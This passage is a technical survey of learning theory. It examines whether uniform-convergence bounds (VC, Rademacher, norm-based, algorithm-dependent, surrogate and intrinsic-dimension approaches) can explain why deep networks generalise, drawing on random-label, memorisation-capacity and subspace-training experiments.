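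Training is random because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary between runs. If the reachable set includes the functions from all possible runs, the argument needs no change. If these random choices are fixed, each choice has its own reachable set and its own success rate on random labels. At least one choice must have a success rate no lower than the average, so its reachable set alone is this large. Success also doesn't seem to depend on a lucky start. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels, and the networks' predictions on the training images converged almost perfectly.

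Zhang and colleagues made their own argument with *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how closely the best function in a class can match random labels on a given set of inputs, on average. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, it is

R = average over random labels σ of [ max over *h* in the class of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Empirical Rademacher complexity equals 1 if the class can fit every labelling, and bounds based on it are then useless. It is computed here on actual images, so replacing the worst-case inputs of VC theory with real photographs doesn't make the bound useful. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the connection between Rademacher complexity and fitting random labels to measure complexity layer by layer, by adding outputs trained to predict random labels from the values inside a network.

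### Does training shrink the class at all?

A reachable set can be too large for the classical bound and still be much smaller than the full hypothesis class. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on *n* distinct inputs of *d* numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below a different projected input. The lowest input then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be found one at a time. But the theorem, like the table network described earlier, shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

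Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information training stores in a model. Language models predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a text. The paper's experiments trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits of information and each sequence 704 bits, and a model can do better than chance only by memorising the sequences. Morris and colleagues define the capacity of a learning algorithm as the most information it stores about any dataset, so capacity, like the reachable set, depends on both the architecture and the training recipe.

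As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Models with eight layers did not store consistently more per weight than models with one. Increasing the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

Training seems to shrink the effective hypothesis class. It apparently doesn't find the bit-extraction solutions behind the VC lower bound, which gain capacity from extra layers and precision. But a capacity of a few bits per weight is still enough for an overparameterised network to memorise its training set. The random-label experiments with images are consistent with this. Attri and Guth found that the width a network needs to fit random labels grows roughly as the 0.4th power of the number of images. Since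 the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, the number of weights needed grows a little more slowly than the number of images.

The largest language models are trained on far more data than they could store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. If 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. It could not memorise random text on the scale of its training data, so the random-label argument does not apply to it directly. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) shows that pretrained models with up to 13 billion weights can still memorise individual random strings of 1,024 tokens.

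### The same procedure on real labels

Although the reachable set is large, the output set for a real task could still be small.

There is good evidence that networks fit real data differently from noise. Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times, each time starting from different random weights and making one pass through the data. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others wrongly in almost every run, whereas noise images differed in difficulty no more than chance would predict. This suggests some real examples are easy because they share patterns the network learns quickly. Arpit and colleagues also counted the validation images so close to a decision boundary that an imperceptible change would alter their predicted class. There were many more after training on noise, so the functions learned from noise were more complicated.

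Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, and the networks made conflicting and increasingly confident predictions on test images. Across starting weights, the predicted label for a test image was uniformly distributed over the classes. Another 20 networks, trained on the true labels, largely agreed on test images. The networks that training can produce thus look like they vary far less in their predictions on the real task, but agreement among 20 networks does not establish uniform convergence, even over this smaller set.

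*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) uses a toy example to show how gradient descent can both memorise random data and generalise from real data. A linear model has six weights, all starting at zero, and four training examples. In the "random" dataset, each example has one private feature that no other example has. In the "real" dataset, the examples also share a sixth feature that predicts every label. Gradient descent updates the weights using the average of the examples' gradients. All four examples contribute to the sixth weight in the same direction, but only one contributes to each private weight, so the sixth grows four times as fast. When the model fits the real dataset perfectly, the sixth weight is 0.8 and the private weights are 0.2. On a new example with label −1, it predicts −0.8. A model trained on the random dataset learns only private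 weights, so it predicts 0 for the new example. That memorising solution would also fit the real dataset perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't reach it there.

Arpit and colleagues concluded that a measure of effective capacity that ignores the data is unlikely to explain generalisation. They also found that regularisation, especially dropout (switching off random units during training), can make random labels harder to fit while leaving performance on real data no worse.

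### The functions reached early in training

Perhaps the functions that training reaches early form a small set. When Arpit and colleagues randomised some labels, accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined as the network memorised the random labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar order in language models that learn arithmetic from data with some wrong answers. At first the models gave the correct answer even to the mislabelled training problems, with close to 100% accuracy after 4,000 steps. Later they memorised the wrong answers but remained almost perfectly accurate on new problems.

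A procedure that always stopped after 12 passes over the training data might have a smaller reachable set than one that continued for 100. The classical bound would apply to it only if its training error on random labels stayed close to chance, and failing to fit them perfectly would not be enough. The bound would also not cover networks that train until they fit their training data perfectly and still generalise. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from stopping early.

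Training may find the general solution first because that solution takes less time to learn. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small language-model architectures on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime number. They also measured how long each model took to memorise random labels with the same information content. Models large enough to memorise the whole training set still generalised immediately if learning the rule was faster than memorising. Larger models memorise faster, and beyond a certain size they fitted the training set first and generalised only later, a delay known as *grokking*. The model size at which learning the rule and memorising took equal time correlated with the size at which this delay began, though with a systematic offset.

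This result counts against one theory that Morris and colleagues mention, that a model generalises because it has no capacity left to memorise. In their experiments on real text, test performance began to improve once the data exceeded the model's capacity. But Song and Ye's smaller models generalised while they still had unused capacity.

### Perfect fits that generalise badly

The reachable set also contains functions that fit the true training labels and fail on new images. Training on the original images plus many test images with wrong labels should return a function that is right on the original images and wrong on the added ones, since networks can fit any mixture of true and random labels. This leaves open whether SGD can reach such a function when all the training labels are correct.

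Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that training can reach solutions that fit the training data but generalize poorly if it starts from unsuitable weights. They trained networks on copies of the training images with random labels, then continued from the resulting weights with the true labels. The table gives their results for ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. Training error on the true labels was essentially zero in every case. Momentum, one of the additions they tested, carries part of each training step over into the next.

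| Training on true labels | Test error from random weights | Test error after random-label training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 15.2% | 44.0% |
| With weight decay | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| With momentum | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| With data augmentation | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| With all three | 4.7% | 4.7% |

From the bad starting point, plain SGD moved the weights a distance of only about 0.2 relative to their size, compared with about 0.9 from random weights. It changed the network only enough to fit the true labels, and kept much of the complicated function it had started with. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in three other architectures and on other image datasets, where accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points. They conclude that SGD's own bias towards simple functions is too weak to overcome a bad start, and that regularisers matter more than people had thought.

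*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels can help later training on different images, because the network still learns something about the statistics of its inputs. It can also hurt, because the network's later layers become specialised. Liu and colleagues had the network relearn the same images it had just memorised with wrong labels, which may be why the damage in their experiments was so large.

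Their results show that SGD can reach functions that generalise badly from some starting weights, even with correct labels. The output set therefore depends on how one draws the starting weights as well as on the task. The results do not show that ordinary training often finds bad solutions. From random weights, plain SGD reached a test error of about 15%, with little variation between runs.

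## Do the bounds recover if only the networks that training picks are counted?

When SGD starts from random weights and trains on correct labels, it seems to rarely return the functions in its reachable set that generalise badly. A bound that excluded those functions might therefore be useful. Theorists first tried to exclude them by limiting the size of the weights. Later they tried bounding only the output set, which is the smallest class that a uniform bound can cover.

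### Capacity measured by the size of the weights

Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, noted that neural networks often performed well with far fewer training examples than weights. He proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number. The bound uses the magnitude of the network's output as well as its sign. If the labels are +1 and −1, the *margin* on an example is the output multiplied by the correct label. A positive margin means the network is right, and the larger it is, the more the output could change before the network became wrong.

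In place of the VC dimension, Bartlett used the *fat-shattering dimension*. A class shatters a set of points at scale γ if each point can have a threshold such that, for every labelling, some function in the class lies on the required side of every threshold by at least γ. The dimension at that scale is the size of the largest such set. Networks with one hidden layer, any number of units and a limit on the size of the weights can have infinite VC dimension, but their fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. If *d* is this dimension at scale γ/16, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

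true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + √( (2/n)(d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)) )

The constants are even worse than those in the VC bound. With 50,000 examples, this bound can beat guessing only if *d* is at most 18, while the VC bound can do so with a VC dimension of up to about 220. But *d* no longer has to grow when the network gets more units.

Linear functions show why the number of weights can drop out. Suppose that the weight vector has length at most A and every input has length at most B. The weight vector that best matches random signs σᵢ points in the direction of Σσᵢxᵢ, so the match is (A/n) times the length of that sum. The signs are independent, so the cross terms cancel on average and the expected squared length is Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nB². The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most AB/√n. For classification with margin γ, this gives a penalty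 of the order of

AB / (γ√n)

Halving all the weights halves every margin too, so the penalty stays the same.

In a deep network, each layer can stretch its input, and the stretching accumulates from layer to layer. In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and separately Neyshabur and three colleagues, derived bounds that take this into account. Without constants and logarithms, the penalty in the version by Neyshabur's group is

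(B L √h / (γ√n)) × ∏ₖ ‖Wₖ‖ × √( Σₖ ‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖²_F / ‖Wₖ‖² )

L is the number of layers and *h* is the number of units in each. The matrix Wₖ holds the weights of layer *k* after training, and Zₖ holds their starting values. The *spectral norm* ‖Wₖ‖ is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector, so the product limits how much a small change in the input can change the network's output. The subscript F marks the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The last factor measures how far training moved the weights relative to each layer's spectral norm. The penalty is small if the network separates the classes widely, stretches its inputs little and stays close to its starting weights.

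Other bounds from the same period multiply the Frobenius norms of the layers. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, explain why this increases the number of examples required. If each of the *L* layers has spectral norm 1 but stretches *r* directions equally, its squared Frobenius norm is *r*, and that number grows as *r* to the power *L*. With ten directions and five layers, that is a factor of 100,000, whereas the product of spectral norms stays at 1. Ledent and colleagues still judge both types of norm-based bound to be largely vacuous, by wide margins.

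Their own bound improves when the weight matrices have low rank, meaning that each layer acts on only a few directions. It then requires on the order of width × rank × L² examples. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units and rank 10, that is about 256,000 examples before constants and logarithms, several times the size of MNIST.

### Bounds that grow with the data

A large bound could still be informative if it rose and fell with test error. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by varying the number of training examples. They trained a fully connected network with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using SGD with a batch size of 1. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. They then evaluated the two spectral bounds from 2017.

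| Setting | Test error | Norm-based bounds | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | n⁻⁰·⁴³ | at least n⁰·⁶⁸ | error −26%, bounds +60% |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | n⁻⁰·⁴⁴ | n⁻⁰·²³ | error −26%, bounds −15% |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n⁻⁰·³⁵ | n⁻⁰·⁰⁷ at best | error −22%, bounds −4% |

In the first setting, more data improved the network but made the norm-based bounds larger. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n⁰·⁴, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to *n*. Together they outweighed the √n in the denominator. Even a VC bound shrinks as data accumulates if the network is fixed.

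The growth depends on the settings, as the table shows, and is worst with very small batches. The bounds also grew for networks with 128 and 2,000 units per layer. Using a larger margin helped little. When Nagarajan and Kolter set γ to the median margin, which puts the error term at 50% from the start, the remaining penalty still grew as n⁰·⁴⁸. They also considered whether the network might simply inflate its outputs on the training images, but the difference between the average margins on training and test images shrank as n⁻⁰·³³. The bounds did not reflect this improvement.

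Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures with the observed generalisation gap. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some tended to be larger for the networks that generalised better. Measures of how much the weights can be disturbed without raising the training error did best. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averaging over many training settings can hide failures. They argued that a measure that explains generalisation should work under each kind of change to those settings, and none they tested did so reliably.

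*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that, for overparameterised models, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. So a useful bound has to include some knowledge of the task or the training procedure.

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained two networks from the same starting weights on different samples of MNIST. The distance between the resulting weights grew with the sample size too, yet all the networks on the straight line between them had the same test error. SGD therefore finds solutions whose weights are far apart but which are about equally accurate, a similarity that the norms don't seem to capture. A bound that described the set of learned functions exactly, rather than through norms, might be much tighter.

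### The smallest possible class

Nagarajan and Kolter took this idea to its limit. Their tightest algorithm-dependent bound is defined in three steps:

1. Choose a collection of datasets of size *n* such that a random sample falls in the collection with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Keep only the functions that the algorithm returns on datasets in the collection.
3. Find the largest difference between true error and training error over every pairing of a kept function with a dataset in the collection.

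The bound is the smallest value obtainable from any choice of collection. The class in step 2 is the output set, minus whatever the algorithm returns on a few atypical samples. No uniform bound on the algorithm's error can use a smaller class. But step 3 also pairs each function with datasets it was not trained on, which affects the bound.

Their main example is a linear classifier. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a signal part, 2y**u**, where **u** is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a noise part with D coordinates. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of a noise vector is about 32. The weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which adds *y* times the input to the weights. After *n* examples, the signal weights are 2n**u** and the noise weights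 are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

The classifier's margin on any example is then the sum of a signal term and noise terms. The signal contributes 2n**u** · 2**u** = 4n/n = 4. On a training example, the noise weights include the example's own noise vector, whose dot product with itself adds about 32. The dot product of two different noise vectors has mean zero and standard deviation 32/√D, so the sum of about *n* of them is a random term with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, this is about 1.

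| Example | Signal | Own noise | Other noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | ±1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | none | ±1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | ±1 | about −28 |

The classifier is right on every training example. On a new example, it fails only if the random term falls more than about four standard deviations below its mean, which happens roughly 4 times in 100,000. But if someone reverses the sign of the noise in every training example and keeps the signal and label unchanged, the classifier misclassifies all of the altered examples.

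Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the negated dataset has the same distribution as the original. For a random sample S and its negated version S′, each of four events has probability at most δ: S lies outside the collection, S′ lies outside it, the classifier trained on S has a high true error, or that classifier fails to misclassify all of S′. If δ is below 1/4, there is a sample for which none of these happens. The classifier trained on that sample is in the class, and S′ is in the collection. Its true error is close to 0 and its error on S′ is 100%, so the tightest bound is close to 100% for every choice of collection.

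Excluding unusual datasets cannot help, because the excluded datasets must have total probability at most δ and must be the same for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad dataset, and together these are as common as the training sets, so they cannot all be excluded. Bounds based on norms also fail here, because the linear penalty AB/(γ√n) does not shrink as the number of examples n grows. A and B are the lengths of the weight vector and the inputs, 6√n and about √32, and the training margin γ is about 36, so the penalty is about 0.94 for any n.

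Once atypical samples are removed, every classifier that training outputs can have negligible true error, yet the bound still fails.

### Two spheres

A linear model with a million noise coordinates, trained in a single pass over the data, is far from ordinary deep learning, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a ReLU network. The inputs were 1,000-dimensional points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had to classify which sphere each point was on. It had one hidden layer of 100,000 units, and they trained it with SGD in batches of 64 on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples.

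Test error fell roughly as n⁻⁰·⁵. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed the bad dataset by moving every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and swapping its label. Because the points are uniformly distributed on both spheres, the new dataset has the same distribution as the old one. The trained network misclassified all of it, even with more than 60,000 points. The boundary between the classes usually runs between the spheres near a random test point, as it should, but near a training point it bends away from that point and passes beyond the other sphere.

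Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations around the training data. The fluctuations occupy so little of the input space that they barely affect test error, but they differ from one training set to the next, which makes the set of networks that training can produce complex.

The experiment is good evidence that SGD can produce such fluctuations without special noise coordinates. It is less clear how common they are. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network made no errors on either the test data or the swapped dataset, so the argument no longer applied. The network also misclassified less of the swapped dataset when it was trained on too many examples for its size. The swap has no obvious equivalent for photographs, because it is unknown which changes to a training set of photographs would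 leave its distribution intact.

### What the result rules out

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training error and true error in either direction. Its proof uses a classifier with low true error but high error on a dataset it was not trained on. In practice the concern is the reverse, low training error with high true error, and a one-sided bound that limits only how far true error exceeds training error would be enough.

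For the output set, however, a one-sided bound is too easy to obtain. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that if an algorithm almost always returns functions with low true error, one can keep just those functions. Training error is never negative, so their true error cannot exceed their training error by much. But proving this bound requires knowing in advance that the algorithm generalises. It is still open whether one can prove a one-sided bound first and derive good generalisation from it. Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing techniques in effect control both sides, and show that this is true of the usual ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds into bounds for a single network.

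They also leave open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), limits the claim to "some example overparameterized settings".

Later accounts sometimes omit these limits. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) cites Nagarajan and Kolter as having proved that every uniform bound over a fixed set of networks must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain networks that memorise random noise. The theorem covers particular constructed tasks, not deep learning as a whole. Memorisation of noise also fits the random-label experiments better than it fits this theorem, because the theorem's class can consist entirely of accurate classifiers. The survey also defines the gap as one-sided,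 and the theorem does not apply to one-sided gaps. It uses the claim to motivate bounds on the path that the weights follow during training, which the next section covers.

### Label noise sets a floor

A simpler argument limits what an effective hypothesis class can do when some labels are wrong. Suppose that each label in a two-class task is flipped with probability *q*, below one half, regardless of the input. If a function disagrees with the unflipped labels on a share *e* of inputs, its true error is

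q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + (1 − 2q)e

The test error is at least *q*, because the input gives no information about which labels are flipped. A network that fits the noisy training labels perfectly has zero training error, so its generalisation gap is at least *q*, and exactly *q* if it has otherwise learned the correct rule.

Any valid bound that covers such a network must therefore allow a gap of at least *q*, however much data there is. In a fixed class with finite VC dimension, the largest gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so no such class can contain the networks that an interpolating procedure returns on noisy data at every sample size. The VC dimension of the output set has to keep growing with *n*, and the sharper VC bound for perfect fits gives a minimum rate. That bound guarantees a true error below 10% once there are more than about 295 examples per unit of VC dimension. With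 10% label noise, the true error can't be below 10%, so for 50,000 examples a class that contains the learned networks must have a VC dimension of at least about 170.

This minimum is low, but it rules out the simplest version of the proposal, that training permanently confines a network to one small class. Networks can still do well with some label noise, as they did in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiment with 5% random labels.

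Noise also limits how loose a bound's constants can be. With *q* = 10%, a bound on the gap must be almost exactly 10% to show that an interpolating network has learned the rule. A bound twice that size allows a true error of 20%, and one five times that size is vacuous. The floor on the gap disappears when the labels are clean, as they are in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, so their result does not depend on it.

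### Counting only functions that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues studied a regression problem with both difficulties and found a uniform bound that overcomes them. The label is a linear function of a few signal features plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The inputs also contain a huge number of junk features that barely vary and are unrelated to the label. The error is the average squared difference between prediction and label, so no predictor can have a true error below σ².

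The algorithm picks the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. The weights on the junk features absorb the noise in the training labels. On new inputs, the contributions of these features nearly cancel, so the predictor behaves like a mildly regularised regression on the signal features. If the total variance of the junk features grows more slowly than *n*, the predictor's true error approaches σ², the best possible value.

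Zhou and colleagues first tried the class of all predictors whose weight vector has a norm no larger than the learned one's. The largest gap between training and true error in this class grows without limit as the sample grows. They then tried the set of predictors that training can output, and reversed the sign of the junk features, much as Nagarajan and Kolter had reversed the noise. In the simplest case, with no signal features, a predictor trained on the reversed inputs fits every label, so it returns minus the label on the original inputs. Each prediction is off by twice the label, which gives an average squared error of 4σ². The predictor's true error is σ², so the gap is 3σ², but a bound would have to limit the gap to about σ² to show that the predictor is nearly optimal. The gap is also at least 3σ² with signal features, and for many other interpolating algorithms.

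What worked was to count only those predictors that are short and also fit the sample at hand. If their weights are at most α times as long as the shortest solution, the largest true error among them approaches

α²σ²

Weights 10% longer than necessary raise the true error by at most 21%, and the shortest solution reaches the optimum. The weights must be short and also fit the training data perfectly, because some short predictors have an enormous gap between training and true error, and some perfect fits have very large weights and predict badly.

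Limiting the class to perfect fits also removes the pair that made the two-sided bounds fail, because a classifier that is wrong on all of S′ doesn't count when S′ is the sample. This restriction is an old one, and the first section's bound for finite classes with a perfect fit uses it too, so Zhou and colleagues have some reason to regard their result as uniform convergence.

The argument needs a bound with a factor of exactly 1, but the proof of an existing bound of the right form gave a factor of 200,000 log³ n. Zhou and colleagues obtained the factor of 1 for linear models with Gaussian inputs, where the worst predictor can be calculated. Their result shows that a uniform bound can in principle explain why an interpolating predictor does well on noisy data, but they have no comparable theorem for deep networks.

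In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020), Bartlett and Long studied the same algorithm, which picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data. They showed that a common type of bound, which depends on the learned model but not on the distribution of the data, must sometimes be very loose for this algorithm. They concluded that a measure of complexity has to take the distribution into account. The bound of Zhou and colleagues does this by including how much the inputs vary in the directions that the sample missed.

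### Replacing the network with a simpler stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, responded to Nagarajan and Kolter in a different way. They accept that the output set can be too complex and apply uniform convergence to a related predictor, which they call a *surrogate*. If *h* is the learned function and *g* is the surrogate, the gap of *h* splits into three parts:

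gap of h = (true error of h − true error of g) + (gap of g) + (training error of g − training error of h)

Only the middle part requires uniform convergence. The surrogate may fit the training data worse than *h*, as long as it belongs to a simpler class.

Their classification example shows how complex an output set can be even when every classifier in it is highly accurate. The inputs are random strings of bits, and a fixed rule gives opposite labels to any string and its mirror image, in which every bit is flipped. The learner returns a classifier that follows this rule, except that it mislabels the mirror image of each training string unless that image is also in the training set. With 1,000 training examples and 40-bit strings, no classifier it returns has a true error above one in a billion.

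Yet the VC dimension of this output set is at least *n*. Training on a string produces the correct label for it, while training on its mirror image instead produces the wrong one. So for any *n* strings that include no mirror images of each other, every possible labelling can be produced by some correctly labelled training set. A high VC dimension in the output set therefore does not imply poor generalisation.

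Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by discarding part of the information about the training set: for every new prediction, they redraw the first *k* bits of each training string at random. This leaves the average true error unchanged but spreads the mistakes over many strings. The original classifier is almost certain to be wrong on every mirror image of its training data, whereas the surrogate is wrong on each with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. With 1,000 examples, 40 bits and *k* = 20, their theorem bounds the original learner's average gap at about 0.7%, while a uniform bound on the learner's own output set would be close to 100%.

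For linear regression, their surrogate is the shortest solution that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. They originally claimed that this needed weaker conditions than an earlier direct analysis by Bartlett and colleagues, but adopted the same conditions after finding an error.

Uniform convergence still has a role when it is applied to a surrogate, though a smaller one. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, an obvious surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has so few remaining weights that even a classical bound is enough to show that it generalises. But a full explanation must also show that the noise weights rarely change the prediction on a new example. That step comes from the calculation with Gaussian noise, which depends on knowing the distribution.

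For a real network, no one knows how to separate the two parts in this way. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that some successful bounds may do so implicitly. Several researchers had obtained much smaller bounds, including the PAC-Bayes bounds covered later, for networks that they first compressed or whose weights they randomly perturbed. Either change could remove the tiny fluctuations around the training data while keeping the large-scale boundary.

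## Does training stay within a few dimensions?

The surrogate argument depends on finding the simple part of a trained network, and one candidate is a small set of directions in weight space. A network with a million weights could move in a million independent directions during training, but several measurements suggest that it moves mostly in a few hundred, or even ten. If capacity depended on this smaller number instead of the number of weights, a bound might become useful.

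However, a low dimension does not imply a low capacity, since the sine functions described earlier have a single parameter and infinite VC dimension. A low dimension limits capacity only if the functions also vary slowly enough along those few dimensions. A bound also needs dimensions that someone could have chosen before seeing the data, because one dimension is always enough in hindsight: every trained network lies on the straight line from its starting weights to its final weights.

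### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, did fix the dimensions in advance. They drew random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with *d* columns, froze both, and trained only the *d* numbers in z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

The network keeps all its weights, but training can change them only along *d* random directions. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest *d* at which training finds a solution.

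"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" gives a toy example with 1,000 weights. The first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the weights can move without breaking any of them. A random subspace almost always contains a solution once it has ten dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

For image classifiers, Li and colleagues counted a network as a solution if it reached 90% of the accuracy of the best normally trained one. By this standard, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of only 750 on MNIST. Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every extra weight added a redundant direction.

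Because θ₀ and P do not depend on the data, the networks in the subspace form a valid hypothesis class. The counting proof for ReLU networks bounds its VC dimension by a quantity of order dL log W, which is still too large to help here. Counting bits gives a tighter bound. If a computer stores each of the 750 numbers in 32 bits, training can choose among at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ networks, so the finite-class formula from the first section applies. The last column below shows the result for 50,000 training images. LeNet is a small convolutional network.

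| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 25% |
| MNIST | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 41% |
| MNIST, pixels rearranged | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 141% |
| MNIST, random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 649% |

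With ten classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. A network with a training error of 10% and a gap of at most 41 points has a true error of at most 51%, so the MNIST bounds are not vacuous. Choosing *d* after looking at the results adds only about 12 to ln|H|, which is negligible. The same architecture needed about 250 times as many dimensions to memorise random labels as to learn to recognise the digits. The reachable set is therefore small for this restricted kind of training, since 750 dimensions are enough for the digits but far too few for the random labels.

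Restricting training to a small random subspace lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues report that matching a well-tuned ordinary network can require almost as many dimensions as there are weights. Their CIFAR-10 figures correspond to a validation accuracy of only about 50%, and for ImageNet they could establish only that a network with 1.2 million weights needs more than 500,000 dimensions. Ordinary training also doesn't stay in the random subspace, so the experiment shows that a small class contains decent networks, but not that SGD picks from such a class when all the weights are free to change. A network trained in the subspace is a compressed network, and a later section covers the bounds for those.

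The measured intrinsic dimension also depends partly on the optimiser. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that gradient descent may fail to find a solution even when the subspace contains one, and that the estimate changes with the tolerance for error. In its experiments, which trained networks to imitate another network, deleting the smallest weights and retraining the rest often gave a low error with fewer parameters than a random subspace needed. Random subspaces therefore tend to overestimate how many parameters a task requires.

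Choosing better directions reduces the number of dimensions further. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) extracts them from an ordinary training run and reports almost the accuracy of regular training with about a tenth as many dimensions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) picks directions by how the final weights respond to small changes in the starting weights. Restricting training to about 750 of the most sensitive directions, or to about 1,000 of the least sensitive, did not significantly harm the final test loss. SGD could make no progress in the large remaining group of directions. But finding these directions takes a training run, so they already contain information about the labels, and a bound would have to account for that information as well as the number of dimensions.

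### Gradients that point in a few directions

Ordinary training doesn't restrict the weights, but its steps might still concentrate in a few directions. Each step moves the weights against the gradient of the *loss*, a smooth measure of how badly the network fits its data, in order to reduce it. The *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how the loss curves. In a task with *k* classes, the loss usually curves much more sharply in about *k* directions than in the rest.

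Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the subspace spanned by these *k* steep directions. They saw this in a fully connected network on MNIST and in two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one of them a ResNet-18. The subspace changed little after about 100 steps. They suggested that learning may happen mostly within this subspace, which has ten dimensions for these tasks.

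Later experiments tested this by altering SGD once the alignment had appeared. When each step kept only its component along the steep directions, the training loss stopped falling before training had finished. A convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images had reached only about 53% training accuracy. When each step instead dropped that component and kept the small remainder, the loss fell as quickly as under ordinary SGD.

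A loss with two weights shows how this can happen:

loss = ½(1000x² + y²)

This is a long valley with steep walls in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently in the y direction. The noise in SGD keeps pushing the weights slightly up the walls. At x = 0.02 and y = 1, the gradient is (20, 1), so it points almost straight across the valley, but y accounts for 0.5 of the total loss of 0.7. Steps in x only return the weights to the floor, so lasting progress comes from the small steps in y. Computing the gradient from the whole training set removes the noise, and the gradient then no longer aligns with the steep direction, although the weights follow nearly the same path.

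*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) accepts that steps in the steep directions do not meaningfully reduce the loss, but argues that fluctuations in these directions push SGD towards regions where the loss curves less.

The gradient's concentration in the steep subspace could not explain generalisation in any case, because it also occurs when networks memorise random labels. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the product of the Hessian and the gradient. They estimated that a random vector in the steep subspace would give a cosine of about 0.87. On MNIST, the cosine was about 0.96 with true labels and 0.86 with random ones, so the gradient was mostly in the steep subspace in both cases.

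### One path for many networks

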